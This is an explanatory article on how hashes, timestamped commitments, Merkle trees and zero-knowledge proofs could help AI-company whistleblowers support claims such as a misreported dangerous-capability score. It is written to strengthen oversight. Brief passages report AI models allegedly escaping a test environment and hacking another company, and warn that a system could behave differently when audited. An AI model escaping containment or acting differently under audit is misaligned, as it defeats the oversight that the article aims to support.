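# Cryptographic Proofs About AI Models as Evidence for Whistleblowers

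## The problem and the cryptographic tools

Cryptographic proofs about AI models are digital records that let one party check a fact about a model without seeing the model. The fact might be that a particular model wrote a particular answer, or that it earned a stated score on a test. The underlying methods date from the 1980s, and researchers began adapting them to neural networks around 2020, mostly with customers and auditors in mind. Another possible user is an employee of an AI company who reports a safety problem and needs outsiders to believe the report.

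### Evidence an employee cannot safely hand over

Suppose an engineer finds that her company's model gives workable instructions for a dangerous procedure, although the company has assured a regulator that it does not. If she reports this to a regulator, an auditor, a court or a journalist, the recipient will have her account and the company's denial, and quite possibly no technical way to tell which is true. Whistleblower law can limit what the company does to her for speaking up, but it does not make her account easier to check. *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, published by The Decoder when California's SB 53 was still a bill, listed whistleblower protection rules among the duties the bill would place on developers of highly capable models.

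The evidence that would settle the matter is usually an artifact that the company holds and wants to keep secret: the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does), its training data, evaluation logs or internal documents. Copying any of these could breach a confidentiality agreement or trade-secret law. How far whistleblower protection would excuse the copying presumably depends on the country, the material and the recipient, so an employee would be unwise to rely on it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies increasingly treat weights and data as trade secrets, and that in some settings, such as medicine, nobody can release the data at all.

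The strongest evidence can also be what a responsible employee should least want to move, because the material itself is dangerous. A log of a model's answers about making a pathogen is a partial set of instructions for making one. A copy of the weights lets whoever obtains it run the model without the company's safeguards, and a newsroom that accepts a copy has to protect it from thieves.

The same problem arises in other areas of law. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) describes loan applicants who must expose personal information, firms that share proprietary information in a negotiation and risk the other side exploiting it if the deal fails, and regulators who make their algorithmic tools easier to evade by disclosing them. Each has to reveal a secret to be believed. The paper proposes proving the fact without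 revealing the secret. Under this approach, the engineer would leave the artifact where it is and take out only a proof about it. Her case is more complicated than the loan applicant's because the secret belongs to someone else.

### Hashes and commitments

A proof about hidden data must identify which data it concerns. The basic tool for this is a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file changes the result. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

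A commitment builds on this idea. It is a short value that fixes a piece of data now, hides it, and lets the holder show later what it was. The usual comparison is a sealed envelope left in public view. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give the two properties that make a commitment secure:

- *Hiding*: the commitment reveals nothing about the data inside it.
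- *Binding*: the holder cannot open it to a different value.

A plain hash binds well, but it hides the data only if nobody could guess them, so practical schemes add a secret random value. A commitment to a model's weights is called a weight commitment. The company can publish the commitment while keeping the weights on its own machines, and outsiders can check later proofs about the model against it.

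A commitment doesn't prove that a log is real, because a person can commit to a forged one just as easily. The holder can also refuse to reveal the log, or destroy it. A US federal court can partly remedy destruction by presuming that electronic records were unfavourable to a party that destroyed them to keep them from the other side. Journalists and employees have no such power. It would be better to learn something about the log without seeing it, which a zero-knowledge proof makes possible.

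### What a zero-knowledge proof is

The prover makes a zero-knowledge proof, and the verifier checks it. The public claim is called the statement, and the secret data that makes the claim true is called the witness.

A standard illustration uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. A woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that the balls differ in colour. He holds both behind his back, shows her one, and hides it again. He then decides whether to swap them, shows her one again, and asks whether he swapped. She can see the colours, so she always answers correctly. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, and each further round would halve it.

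Here the woman is the prover and her friend the verifier. The statement is that the balls differ, and the witness is her knowledge of which is which. The exchange has the three properties that cryptographers require:

- *Completeness*: an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement.
- *Soundness*: a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

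The third property has an exact test. The woman told her friend only whether he had swapped the balls, which he already knew. He could have written a record of the whole exchange without her, and no reader could have told it from a real one. If a verifier can simulate the conversation in this way, he cannot have learned anything about the witness from it.

For AI models, the statement is about a computation. In the notation of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the prover produces a proof π that she computed a function F(x, w) correctly, where x is public and w is private. In a proof of inference, which means running a trained model on an input to get an output, x contains the weight commitment, the input and the output, and w contains the weights. The prover is roughly claiming, "I know weights that match this commitment, and they turn this prompt into this answer." The recipient can check this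 claim without receiving the weights.

The words "I know" matter in that sentence, as Balan and colleagues illustrate with SHA-256. There are twice as many 257-bit inputs as 256-bit fingerprints, so some pair of inputs must share a fingerprint. This counting argument proves that such a pair exists, but it doesn't produce one. Likewise, some set of numbers might match a given hash and yield a given answer even if no company ever trained a model with those numbers. A useful proof has to show that the prover actually holds the witness, and cryptographers call this a proof of knowledge.

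Soundness also comes in two strengths. Strict soundness holds against a cheat with unlimited computing power. Many practical systems, including the one that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use, are sound only against a cheat with limited computing power, so they depend on certain mathematical problems remaining hard to solve. A recipient today gives up little by accepting this, since digital signatures and online banking rely on similar assumptions.

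### Interactive and non-interactive proofs

The exchange with the balls is interactive, because the verifier has to take part and make unpredictable choices. A record of the exchange convinces nobody else, because the friend could have invented it. A film would be no better, because the two of them could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. A journalist who took part in an interactive proof with a source might be entirely convinced but have no evidence that would convince an editor or a judge.

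A non-interactive proof avoids this. The prover makes a single file, and anyone who has the file and the public statement can check it. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir described the most common way to turn an interactive proof into a non-interactive one. The prover fixes her opening messages, then hashes them and uses the result in place of the verifier's random choices. She cannot pick convenient questions, because any change to her messages changes the hash unpredictably. But she can retry in private as often as she likes. A one-in-a-million chance of a false proof passing would be too high, because a computer can make a million attempts quickly, so designers aim for a chance so small that retrying is hopeless. The method also relies on the hash function behaving as if its outputs were random.

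Non-interactive proofs are more useful to a whistleblower. A regulator can pass the file to an outside expert, and a source who wants no further contact only has to send it once. But the source loses control over who checks it.

### From 1985 to neural networks

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s; Weiss (2023), in *These researchers are terrified of A.I*, dates the idea to 1985. Cryptocurrencies later used the proofs commercially to hide the details of users' transactions. Kroll extended their use to holding institutions to account in *Accountable Algorithms*, his 2015 doctoral thesis at Princeton, which dealt with automated decisions such as choosing taxpayers for audit or travellers for a search. He argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that such a process is fair, and that it can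 help people cheat. He proposed that the decision-maker commit to its rules and then prove, case by case, that it had followed them, so that a court or legislature could review the decisions afterwards. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) presented the proposal to lawyers in a law review article with the same title. In their version, an agency makes separate commitments to its policy, to the data in a case and to the outcome, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that applying the policy to the data produces the outcome.

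Neural networks were much harder to write proofs for, because one answer can require billions of arithmetic operations and the proof has to cover all of them. The first systems appeared from about 2020. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, they could take days to prove a single run of even a toy model, and proofs for models in real use became possible only around 2022. Weiss reports that in 2023 Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who was about to join the University of Illinois, built a proof for the system that ranks posts on Twitter, whose owner had released the code but not the weights. Waiwitlikhit, Kang and their co-authors extended the method from running a model to training one, for image classifiers and simple recommender systems. Proofs for large language models remained impractical for longer. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes proofs as historically many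 orders of magnitude slower than inference, with the gap closing over the past two years. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes it as a prototype that proves a specific language model generated a specific reply, tested on a model with 400 billion parameters. Earlier statements about which models are too large to prove may be out of date.

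### Willing and unwilling provers

Nearly all of this work assumes a prover who wants to prove something. Balan and colleagues start from a customer who pays for one model and may be getting a cheaper one, and from companies that must satisfy regulators under the European Union's AI Act without exposing their secrets. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, asks how anyone can verify a model's output when its owner "cannot (or will not)" reveal the parameters. Even that owner, who refuses to disclose the model, is willing to run the prover. FlashProve follows the same pattern: as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) recounts, the provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists four uses that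 Anthropic proposes:

- letting independent evaluators confirm that the model they test is the one on offer to the public;
- detecting a compromised server;
- demonstrating that a security analysis used a particular model;
- supporting regulators who require companies to serve only approved models.

An employee's report against the company is not on the list.

The omission is understandable, because a whistleblower's case usually lacks a willing prover. The company has the weights, the logs and the computing power, and it has good reason not to prove a fact that damages it. In the audit scheme of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, an outsider may ask for any test of the model or its training data, but the company runs the test and releases the proof. Soundness stops the company from proving a false claim but doesn't force it to prove a damaging true one. A refusal is also weak evidence, since proofs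 of inference for large models are still expensive and a company can plausibly cite the cost.

The employee might make the proof herself while she still has access, but she would need the witness, the machines and time to use both unobserved, and she would again face some of the legal risk that the proof was meant to spare her. Even if her proof were valid, the recipient would still need to know whether its commitment is to the company's real model or to one she prepared.

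None of this rules the tools out, but they differ in how much cooperation they need. Anyone with access to a log can hash it on a laptop in a few seconds, though the hash alone establishes very little. A proof of inference establishes much more, but producing one requires the cooperation of whoever holds the weights. Code for doing so is now public, but Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* notes that the FlashProve repository labels it an unmaintained research artifact, and that Anthropic has announced no integration into its commercial services. For any tool a whistleblower might consider, the main questions are therefore what exactly it establishes, who must cooperate to produce the evidence, and whether anyone can use it now.

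## Turning an allegation into a statement that can be proved

A zero-knowledge proof establishes one exact statement about a computation, and people rarely make allegations in that form. The allegation "The company hid how dangerous its model is" combines a measurement, a comparison with something the company published, and an accusation about what people knew. Before an employee can use any cryptographic tool, she has to split the allegation into separate claims and identify which ones a proof could establish.

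### A score of 62 against a published 31

Take an invented case. An AI company tests a new model on 100 tasks that measure whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The report that the company publishes at release gives the result as 31 tasks solved. An engineer at the company has seen an internal record that gives 62, and she reports that the company misstated the result. Her allegation contains five claims:

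1. A record showing 62 existed on a given date, before the company published.
2. The record is the company's.
3. The model tested in it is the released model.
4. That model solves 62 of those 100 tasks.
5. Managers knew about the 62 when they published 31.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. The record might be a genuine log of an earlier version, which scored 62 before the company trained it to refuse such requests. It might concern the right model but contain a grading error. Or it might be entirely correct but never have reached the people who wrote the public report.

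The claims also need different evidence. A dated hash can show that the record existed by a certain day, but not that it is genuine. A digital signature from the company's systems could show where it came from. A weight commitment published at release could tie the tested model to the released one, and proofs of inference on the 100 tasks could establish the score. A proof of computation cannot establish what the managers knew.

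The separate pieces of evidence have to concern the same objects. Balan and colleagues point out that a series of proofs covers the whole AI development process only if each step's input is verifiably the previous step's output. They knew of no system in 2025 that linked every step. In the engineer's case, the weight commitment is the link. If nobody can connect the commitment in her proof of the score to the released model, she has shown only that some model scores 62. The company's own proofs need the same link. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software behaved differently during audits than in ordinary use, and warn that an AI system could do the same.

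A recipient can't be more confident in the whole allegation than in its least certain part. Suppose a regulator is almost certain of the score but thinks it only 60% likely that the tested model is the released one. The regulator can then be at most 60% confident in the whole allegation. A stronger proof of the score would barely help, so the engineer would do better to look for evidence that the two models are the same.

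### Writing the score as a computation

Scaramuzza and colleagues write statements of this kind as C(x, w) = y, where C is the computation, x and w are again its public and private inputs, and y is the public output. For the claim about the score, these would be:

- *x*: the weight commitment, the tasks (or a commitment to them, if they are too dangerous to publish), the test settings and the grading program;
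- *w*: the weights, the secret random value used in the commitment, and the model's answers;
- *y*: the number 62.

The prover claims to know weights that match the commitment and score 62 on those tasks, under those settings, with that grading program. The proof does not reveal the model's dangerous answers.

The statement has to include the settings because "the model solves 62 of 100 tasks" is not yet a definite claim. The 31 may count tasks solved at the first attempt, and the 62 may count those solved in any of several attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 31% chance of success, the expected share solved within k attempts would be 1 − 0.69ᵏ, which is 52% for two attempts and 67% for three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gain would be smaller, but this difference alone could explain much of the gap without anyone having lied. Access to tools, a longer time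 limit, or switching off the safeguards could also explain much of it. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 31 tasks, because if the tasks were independent, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of at most about 7 tasks.

A proof of 62 under one group of settings and a proof of 31 under another can therefore both be valid. To contradict the published report, the engineer needs a score of 62 under the settings that the report describes, but the report may not describe them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. She might then argue that the report misleads by omission, but that is a legal argument, which a cryptographic proof can't settle.

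How the answers were graded also limits what can be proved. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies how to check an AI system's claim while keeping the underlying data confidential. Its formal model assumes a public computation that accepts or rejects the output and may consult an "oracle", an outside source of answers. The proof can include the grading if a program graded the 100 tasks, but if a biologist graded them by reading the answers, a proof can show that her recorded grades add up to 62, not that she graded well.

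According to the same paper, the verifier learns nothing about the hidden data "beyond what the claim itself reveals". Here, the claim publicly reveals roughly how capable the model is at a dangerous task, and if only six people saw the figure of 62, the company will know where to look for the source. A vaguer statement, such as "more than 50", might be enough for a regulator and would reveal slightly less.

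### Which claims a computation can settle

The table applies the same analysis to the main types of claim that an employee might make.

| Type of claim | Public statement | Secret witness | Who holds the witness | Can a computation settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of a model | The tested weights are the ones in the commitment published at release | The weights and the commitment's random value | The company | Yes, if the company published a commitment to the weights it really released |
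| A single output | The model behind this commitment gave this answer to this prompt | The weights | The company | Yes |
| An aggregate score | The model solves 62 of these 100 tasks under these settings | The weights, the answers and often the tasks | The company; an outside evaluator may hold the tasks | Yes, if a program can do the grading |
| A training fact | This algorithm, run on the committed data, produced these weights | The training data and the weights at each stage | The company | In principle; in practice only for limited models |
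| Absence of a test or safeguard | No such test appears in the committed records | The records | The company | Only for the committed records |
| A person's knowledge or intent | Managers knew about the 62 when they published 31 | None that a program could check | The managers hold the knowledge; others may hold messages or memories | No |

The company holds nearly every witness, but the engineer can sometimes prove a weaker statement with one she has. If she has lawful access to the log, she could prove that a file with a certain hash contains the line reporting 62. The witness is the log, and the computation is tiny compared with running the model 100 times. But the proof would show only what the file contains. Anyone could write a file with that line in it, so its value as evidence would depend mostly on establishing where the file came from.

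Balan and colleagues point out that a proof of training can hide the data and the weights but not the training procedure, because the procedure is part of what the verifier checks. A company that treats its training methods as a trade secret would therefore have a reason to refuse to provide such a proof. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check the proof privately and issue a certificate instead.

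### Why absence resists proof

Suppose a colleague of the engineer says that the company never ran a cyberattack test that its safety policy promises. The company could commit to its test records, and a program could search them and prove that they contain no such test. This would prove the allegation only if the commitment included records of every test the company ran. The commitment's binding property stops the company from changing the records afterwards, but it doesn't show that the company included all of them.

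This is the completeness problem, which is unrelated to the "completeness" of a proof system. A dishonest company could use the gap against the engineer. It could commit to all its test logs except the one that shows 62, and then produce a proof, which would pass every check, that no committed log shows a score above 31.

Cryptography can prove negative claims about a fixed object. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) presents a way to prove that a secret system satisfies a public formal specification. Model checking is an older method of verifying a system's possible behaviour against such a specification, and the "model" is a mathematical description of the system, not an AI model. A company could use the paper's method to prove that a particular controller never enters a forbidden state, but the proof wouldn't show that the company has no second controller. The method also requires a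 formal specification, and nobody has a satisfactory one for "never helps anyone make a weapon".

Training data are a partial exception. Suppose a proof shows that a public algorithm, starting from known weights and using exactly the committed data, produced the released weights. Then the company can't have trained that model on extra documents and left them out of the commitment, because the extra training would have changed the weights. Test logs can't be checked for completeness this way, because running a test doesn't change the weights.

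The completeness problem also affects the two sides differently. One authentic record of a 62 refutes the claim that no test ever exceeded 31, however many other records are missing. The company can refute the colleague's allegation by producing the test, but no proof can confirm the allegation. He may do better to look for a contradiction with something the company has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that an employee who knows of no violation may still know something inconsistent with an official declaration. If the company has told a regulator that it ran the test in March, and he knows that the test team had no access to the model until April, he can give the regulator a specific discrepancy to pursue.

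Auditors with inside access have a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and judged in January 2026 that the top two were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. The proposed audits draw on governance records and staff interviews as well as access to the models. This seems right to me, because people may remember a test that the records omit.

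### Knowledge and intent

The engineer's fifth claim is that managers knew. She may be able to show that someone sent the figure of 62 to a manager's account three days before publication. A signature and a reliable date could authenticate the message, but they would not prove that the manager opened it, believed it, or thought 62 was the fairer figure. Courts settle such questions by drawing inferences from documents and testimony.

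The question can decide whether the company broke the law. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill. Even if the score of 62 were proved flawlessly, the company could concede it and argue that its managers reasonably regarded 31 as the better measurement. It could also argue that the 62 came from an exploratory run, because the required summaries cover only assessments made under the company's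 own published framework.

A current lawsuit makes similar claims. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced in November 2026 that it was suing OpenAI for "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit concerns an attack in July in which it alleges that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. No court has ruled on these allegations. Logs and committed configuration files might help show what the models did and how the company had set up the environment. But OpenAI has itself called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), so proving that the attack happened is probably not the hard part. Determining what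 the company knew and whether its safeguards were adequate requires evidence and judgement.

### The standard a report has to meet

Whistleblower laws often protect employees who turn out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. SB 53's whistleblower section, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects an employee in a safety role who has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. California's general whistleblower law uses the same phrase for reports of lawbreaking, according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A federal bill for AI workers would also apply a reasonable-belief standard, but The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes it as still pending in November 2026.

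An engineer who has read an apparently genuine log showing 62 would probably meet this standard, even if the company later produced an innocent explanation. She doesn't need a proof of inference. If she sues for retaliation, she must show that her protected report probably contributed to the company's treatment of her. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report. A dated record of what she saw could help show that her belief was reasonable at the time, which is much easier to establish than the model's true score.

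The standard for using a company's internal channel is lower still. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for safety employees who believe "in good faith" that there is a danger or a violation. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an employee who acts in good faith but lacks reasonable cause would have no retaliation claim under that section if the company identified and punished her. The section protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

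Protecting a whistleblower does not oblige anyone to act on the report. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the state agencies concerned need specialised expertise to evaluate such reports, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. A proof could persuade an official who can't judge the engineer's technical account, and could do so before the company releases the model more widely. These limits are also a reason to present the case as a false statement rather than as a danger. Experts could disagree for months about whether a score of 62 amounts to a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Whether the company published 31 after measuring 62 under the same settings is a much narrower question.

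Even without a proof, a precise statement gives the recipient something to investigate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a system in which companies disclose their own evidence and government bodies verify it. An official who knows the date of the test, the settings and the hash of the log can ask the company for that log and check whether the file it provides matches the hash.

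## Committing to a record with a hash

The engineer who has seen a log with the score of 62 can commit to its contents without taking a copy out of the building. She leaves with two 32-byte numbers, a commitment and the random value used to make it. Neither number on its own reveals anything about the log. If an official later obtains the log from the company, the two numbers are enough to check whether it is the file she saw.

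### The procedure

1. *Fix the exact bytes.* She chooses one file, exactly as the company's system stores it, and notes its name, location and size. She doesn't open it and save it again, because saving can change the bytes.
2. *Make a salt.* A salt is a random value that goes into a hash along with the data. She generates one of 256 bits with a cryptographic random-number generator.
3. *Compute the commitment.* She puts the salt in front of the record and hashes the two together: C = H(salt || record). Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means "followed by".
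4. *Get an independent timestamp.* She sends C to a timestamping service, which returns a signed statement of the time.
5. *Lodge C.* She gives C and the timestamp to her lawyer or to the recipient of her report, and keeps the salt somewhere safe.
6. *Open it later.* She reveals the salt. Anyone who has the salt and the record can repeat step 3 and see whether the result is C.

OpenSSL, a free program available for most computers, can make the salt, compute the hash and prepare the timestamp request. These steps take a few minutes. They don't conceal that she read the file, and monitoring software on a work computer may record the commands she ran.

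### Binding and hiding

The binding property depends on collision resistance, which means nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. To open C both as a log showing 62 and as a log showing 31, the engineer would need two combinations of salt and record with the same hash. For a sound 256-bit hash, the best general method of finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten trillion years on a machine making a billion billion attempts a second. The length of the salt must be fixed in advance; otherwise, she could move the first byte of the record to the end of the salt and open the same C to a slightly different record.

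The hiding property depends on the salt and on the hash being one-way, meaning that nobody can work back from the output to the input. One-wayness alone is not enough when the record is easy to guess. Suppose the record is a single line and a reader knows everything in it except the score, which is between 0 and 100. Without a salt, the reader can hash all 101 possible lines and see which one gives C. If the reader also knows the year but not the exact date, finding the line takes at most 365 × 101 = 36,865 guesses, which a laptop can make in a fraction of a second. With a salt, the reader would have to try every line with each of 2²⁵⁶ possible salts. A one-way function could still leak part of its input, so the usual argument for hiding also assumes that the hash behaves like a random function.

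The salt matters most against the company, which already has the file and so doesn't have to guess its contents. If the engineer published an unsalted hash, the company could hash every log on its servers, find the one that matches, and look up who had opened it.

Both properties depend on a sound hash function. SHA-1 is unsuitable because in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports further attacks in 2026 on SHA-1 and on Poseidon, a hash designed for use inside zero-knowledge proofs. An attack can be a real advance without coming close to letting anyone forge a file, but a commitment may have to stay secure through years of investigation. A cautious employee could commit to the record twice, once with SHA-256 and once with SHA-3, using a separate salt each time. She would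 then have to break both functions to open the pair to two different records, but a weakness in either one might reveal the record.

### Dating the commitment

If the log has no reliable date, the company can say that the engineer invented it after her dismissal. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), an internet standard better known as RFC 3161, sets out the usual remedy. A timestamping authority receives a hash, adds the time and a unique serial number, signs the result and returns it as a "token". The standard forbids the authority to examine the hash beyond checking its type and length, or to identify the requester in the token. The engineer therefore doesn't have to reveal the log to the service or her name in the token. The service may still see her network address, and some services require customers to identify themselves.

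The token shows that C existed by the stated time, but not when the company created the log. A token dated before the company published its figure of 31 would rule out that the engineer made up the figure of 62 in response.

Anyone who steals an authority's signing key can produce backdated tokens, and Adams and colleagues advise that nobody should then trust any token signed with that key. The authority's own record of the tokens it issued may help to separate genuine ones from forgeries. Adams and colleagues also mention a simpler precaution, which is to get tokens from two different authorities. Signing keys also have a limited life, so the standard recommends stamping an old token again before trust in it lapses. An employee whose complaint may take years to resolve would benefit from a calendar reminder to do this.

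Timestamps can also link people. If two employees stamp the unsalted hash of the same file, anyone who sees both tokens can infer from the matching hashes that both employees saw the same document. The hashes differ if each employee uses her own salt.

A lawyer's dated letter recording C can serve as a second, less technical timestamp. The lawyer can also explain to a court what the client gave them and when.

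### Opening one record out of 1,024

Suppose the log has 1,024 records. One gives the total score, and many of the others contain the model's answers about pathogens, which the engineer doesn't want to share. If she hashes the log as a single file, nobody can check the commitment without the whole file. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s, lets her commit to all the records at once and reveal only one.

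She generates a separate salt for each record and hashes the two together, producing 1,024 hashes called leaves. She then joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. She repeats this until one hash, the root, remains, which takes ten rounds in all because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The 32-byte root commits her to the whole log, so she timestamps and lodges only the root.

To open the record with the score, she reveals the record, its salt, and the ten hashes needed to recompute the root. The recipient hashes the record with its salt, combines the result with the first of the ten hashes, combines that result with the second, and so on. If the final result matches the root, the record was in the log she committed to. The ten hashes take up 10 × 32 = 320 bytes. A log of about a million records would need only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

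The other 1,023 records stay hidden, although the recipient learns the opened record's position in the log. Each record needs its own salt because one of the ten hashes is the leaf of a neighbouring record, and the recipient could otherwise test guesses about that neighbour. Good designs also mark leaves and joined pairs differently, for instance with an extra byte at the start, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

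The recipient can also use the Merkle tree to test for a bluff. In 2010, WikiLeaks posted a 1.4-gigabyte encrypted file labelled "insurance". In *WikiLeaks Insurance File*, Schneier pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether it contained embarrassing secrets or random data. He proposed encrypting each document under its own key, so that WikiLeaks could open one chosen at random. With a Merkle tree, a regulator could name 20 of the 1,024 positions and ask the engineer to open them. If a tenth of the records were junk, the regulator would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one. A forger who had written 1,024 plausible records would pass, so the test mainly catches crude bluffs.

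### Matching a record obtained from the company

In the application most useful to a whistleblower, she submits only the commitment, without any part of the record, and tells the regulator which file to ask for. The regulator uses its legal powers to obtain the file from the company, she supplies the salt, and the regulator computes H(salt || file).

If the result is C, the company's file is byte for byte the one she committed to, and nobody has altered it since the date on the timestamp. The match also supports her account, since she could have computed C only with the file or with help from someone who had it. Because the company produced the file, the regulator also has good evidence of where it came from, which a hash alone does not provide.

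The commitment can also be useful before anyone opens it. If the company knows that an employee has lodged a commitment but doesn't know which file it covers, altering any relevant record risks exposure.

To open the commitment, the engineer needs the salt and either the record or access to the authority's copy. She should also keep the timestamp token and a note of the hash function and the exact procedure. Nobody can check C without the salt, so leaving a sealed copy of it with her lawyer is a sensible backup. If she kept no copy of the record and no authority ever obtains one, there is nothing to check the 32-byte value C against.

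A mismatch is much harder to interpret. The company may have edited the file, or the engineer may have committed to a forgery. But the logging system may also have added lines to the file after she hashed it, someone may have exported it in another format, the regulator may have received a different version, or she may have written down the wrong salt. No one can tell from the two hashes how much of the file differs.

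Re-saving a file is probably the most common innocent cause of a mismatch. Arizona Daily Independent's *WikiLeaks Tweets Hash Codes, Worry For Assange, Damaging Info On Kerry Expected* demonstrates this by hashing a Word document before and after converting it to another format. The two files may look the same on screen, but their bytes differ. Balan and colleagues describe how C2PA, an industry standard for recording the origin of images and other media, handles this problem. It uses exact hashes as "hard bindings" and adds "soft bindings", such as fingerprints and watermarks, which can still identify a file after a change of format. For a text log, the engineer could make a second commitment to the plain text alone, with a stated character encoding and line endings.

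With a Merkle tree, the regulator can find which records don't match. Suppose the engineer kept all 1,024 leaves and their salts, about 64 kilobytes, and the regulator checks the company's log against them. If every record matches except the one with the score, she evidently had access to the real log, and either she or the company changed that record. The regulator can take the company's version, put in each score from 0 to 100, and hash each result with her salt. If the version with 62 matches, that is what she committed to, even if she no longer has a copy. This search is possible because there are few possible scores, which is also why an unsalted hash was unsafe. The regulator still has to find out who changed the record, but if the matching records include the results of the individual tasks, it can add them up to check the score.

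### Many commitments and one opening

Someone can make many contradictory commitments and later open only the convenient one. A forger could write 101 versions of the log, one for each possible score, and timestamp a commitment to each. Once he knew which score would do the most damage, he could reveal that version, with its genuine timestamp, and conceal the other 100.

This trick is a serious problem when the only copy of the file comes from the source. It achieves little when the authority has the company's own file, because that file is the main evidence and a matching hash can't change the score in it. A recipient should therefore give more weight to a commitment that the source gave the recipient at the outset than to one that she produces later with an old timestamp. A public list that nobody can delete entries from also helps, because readers can see how many commitments remain unopened,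 but only if they know the source used no other list.

Even a single early commitment shows neither authorship, which takes something like a digital signature, nor truth.

### Hashing a whole model

The same procedure works on a model's weights, but only for someone who can read all of them. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Hashing it at one gigabyte a second takes about 13 minutes, so the usual obstacle is access rather than computing power. Few employees are likely to have permission to read the full weights of a leading model, and a company that guards them closely may notice someone reading all 800 gigabytes. An employee who can only send prompts to the model can't compute the hash.

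The same model weights can also give different hashes if the company splits them into files differently or stores them at a different precision. A proof of inference may also need a weight commitment in a special form, which an ordinary hash of the files doesn't provide. In most cases, only the company can realistically make a weight commitment.

### Standards, public logs and court rules

The technology for committing to ordinary files is old and widely used. RFC 3161 dates from August 2001, and commercial services and free software support it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, has used Merkle trees since 2013. These let outsiders detect whether a log's operator has removed or altered an entry. Sigstore, an open-source project, keeps a similar public log of software signatures. Its tool for AI models hashes each file in a model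 and signs the list of hashes. These systems serve publishers who want to be publicly identified. Sigstore's usual procedure puts the signer's email address in the public log, which would expose an anonymous source.

American courts already accept hashes for the limited purpose of authenticating copies of digital data. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14), in force since December 2017, a party can now authenticate data copied from a device, storage medium or file with a written certification from a qualified person instead of a witness in court. The committee note in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* explains that the person can certify that the copy and the original have the same hash, which reliably shows that they are exact duplicates. *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)* (2023) lists text messages and recordings among the material that parties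 can admit this way.

The certification establishes only that the copy is authentic. The other side can still object that the contents are irrelevant or are hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove what it asserts. The committee gives the example of a criminal defendant who accepts that the copy of a hard drive is exact but denies having put the information there. An AI company might similarly accept that a log came from its server but argue that someone else had edited it. On a companion rule for computer-generated records, U.S. Courts add that authenticating a spreadsheet shows only that it came from the computer, not that its figures are reliable. A company could likewise object that an automatically generated score of 62 is unreliable.

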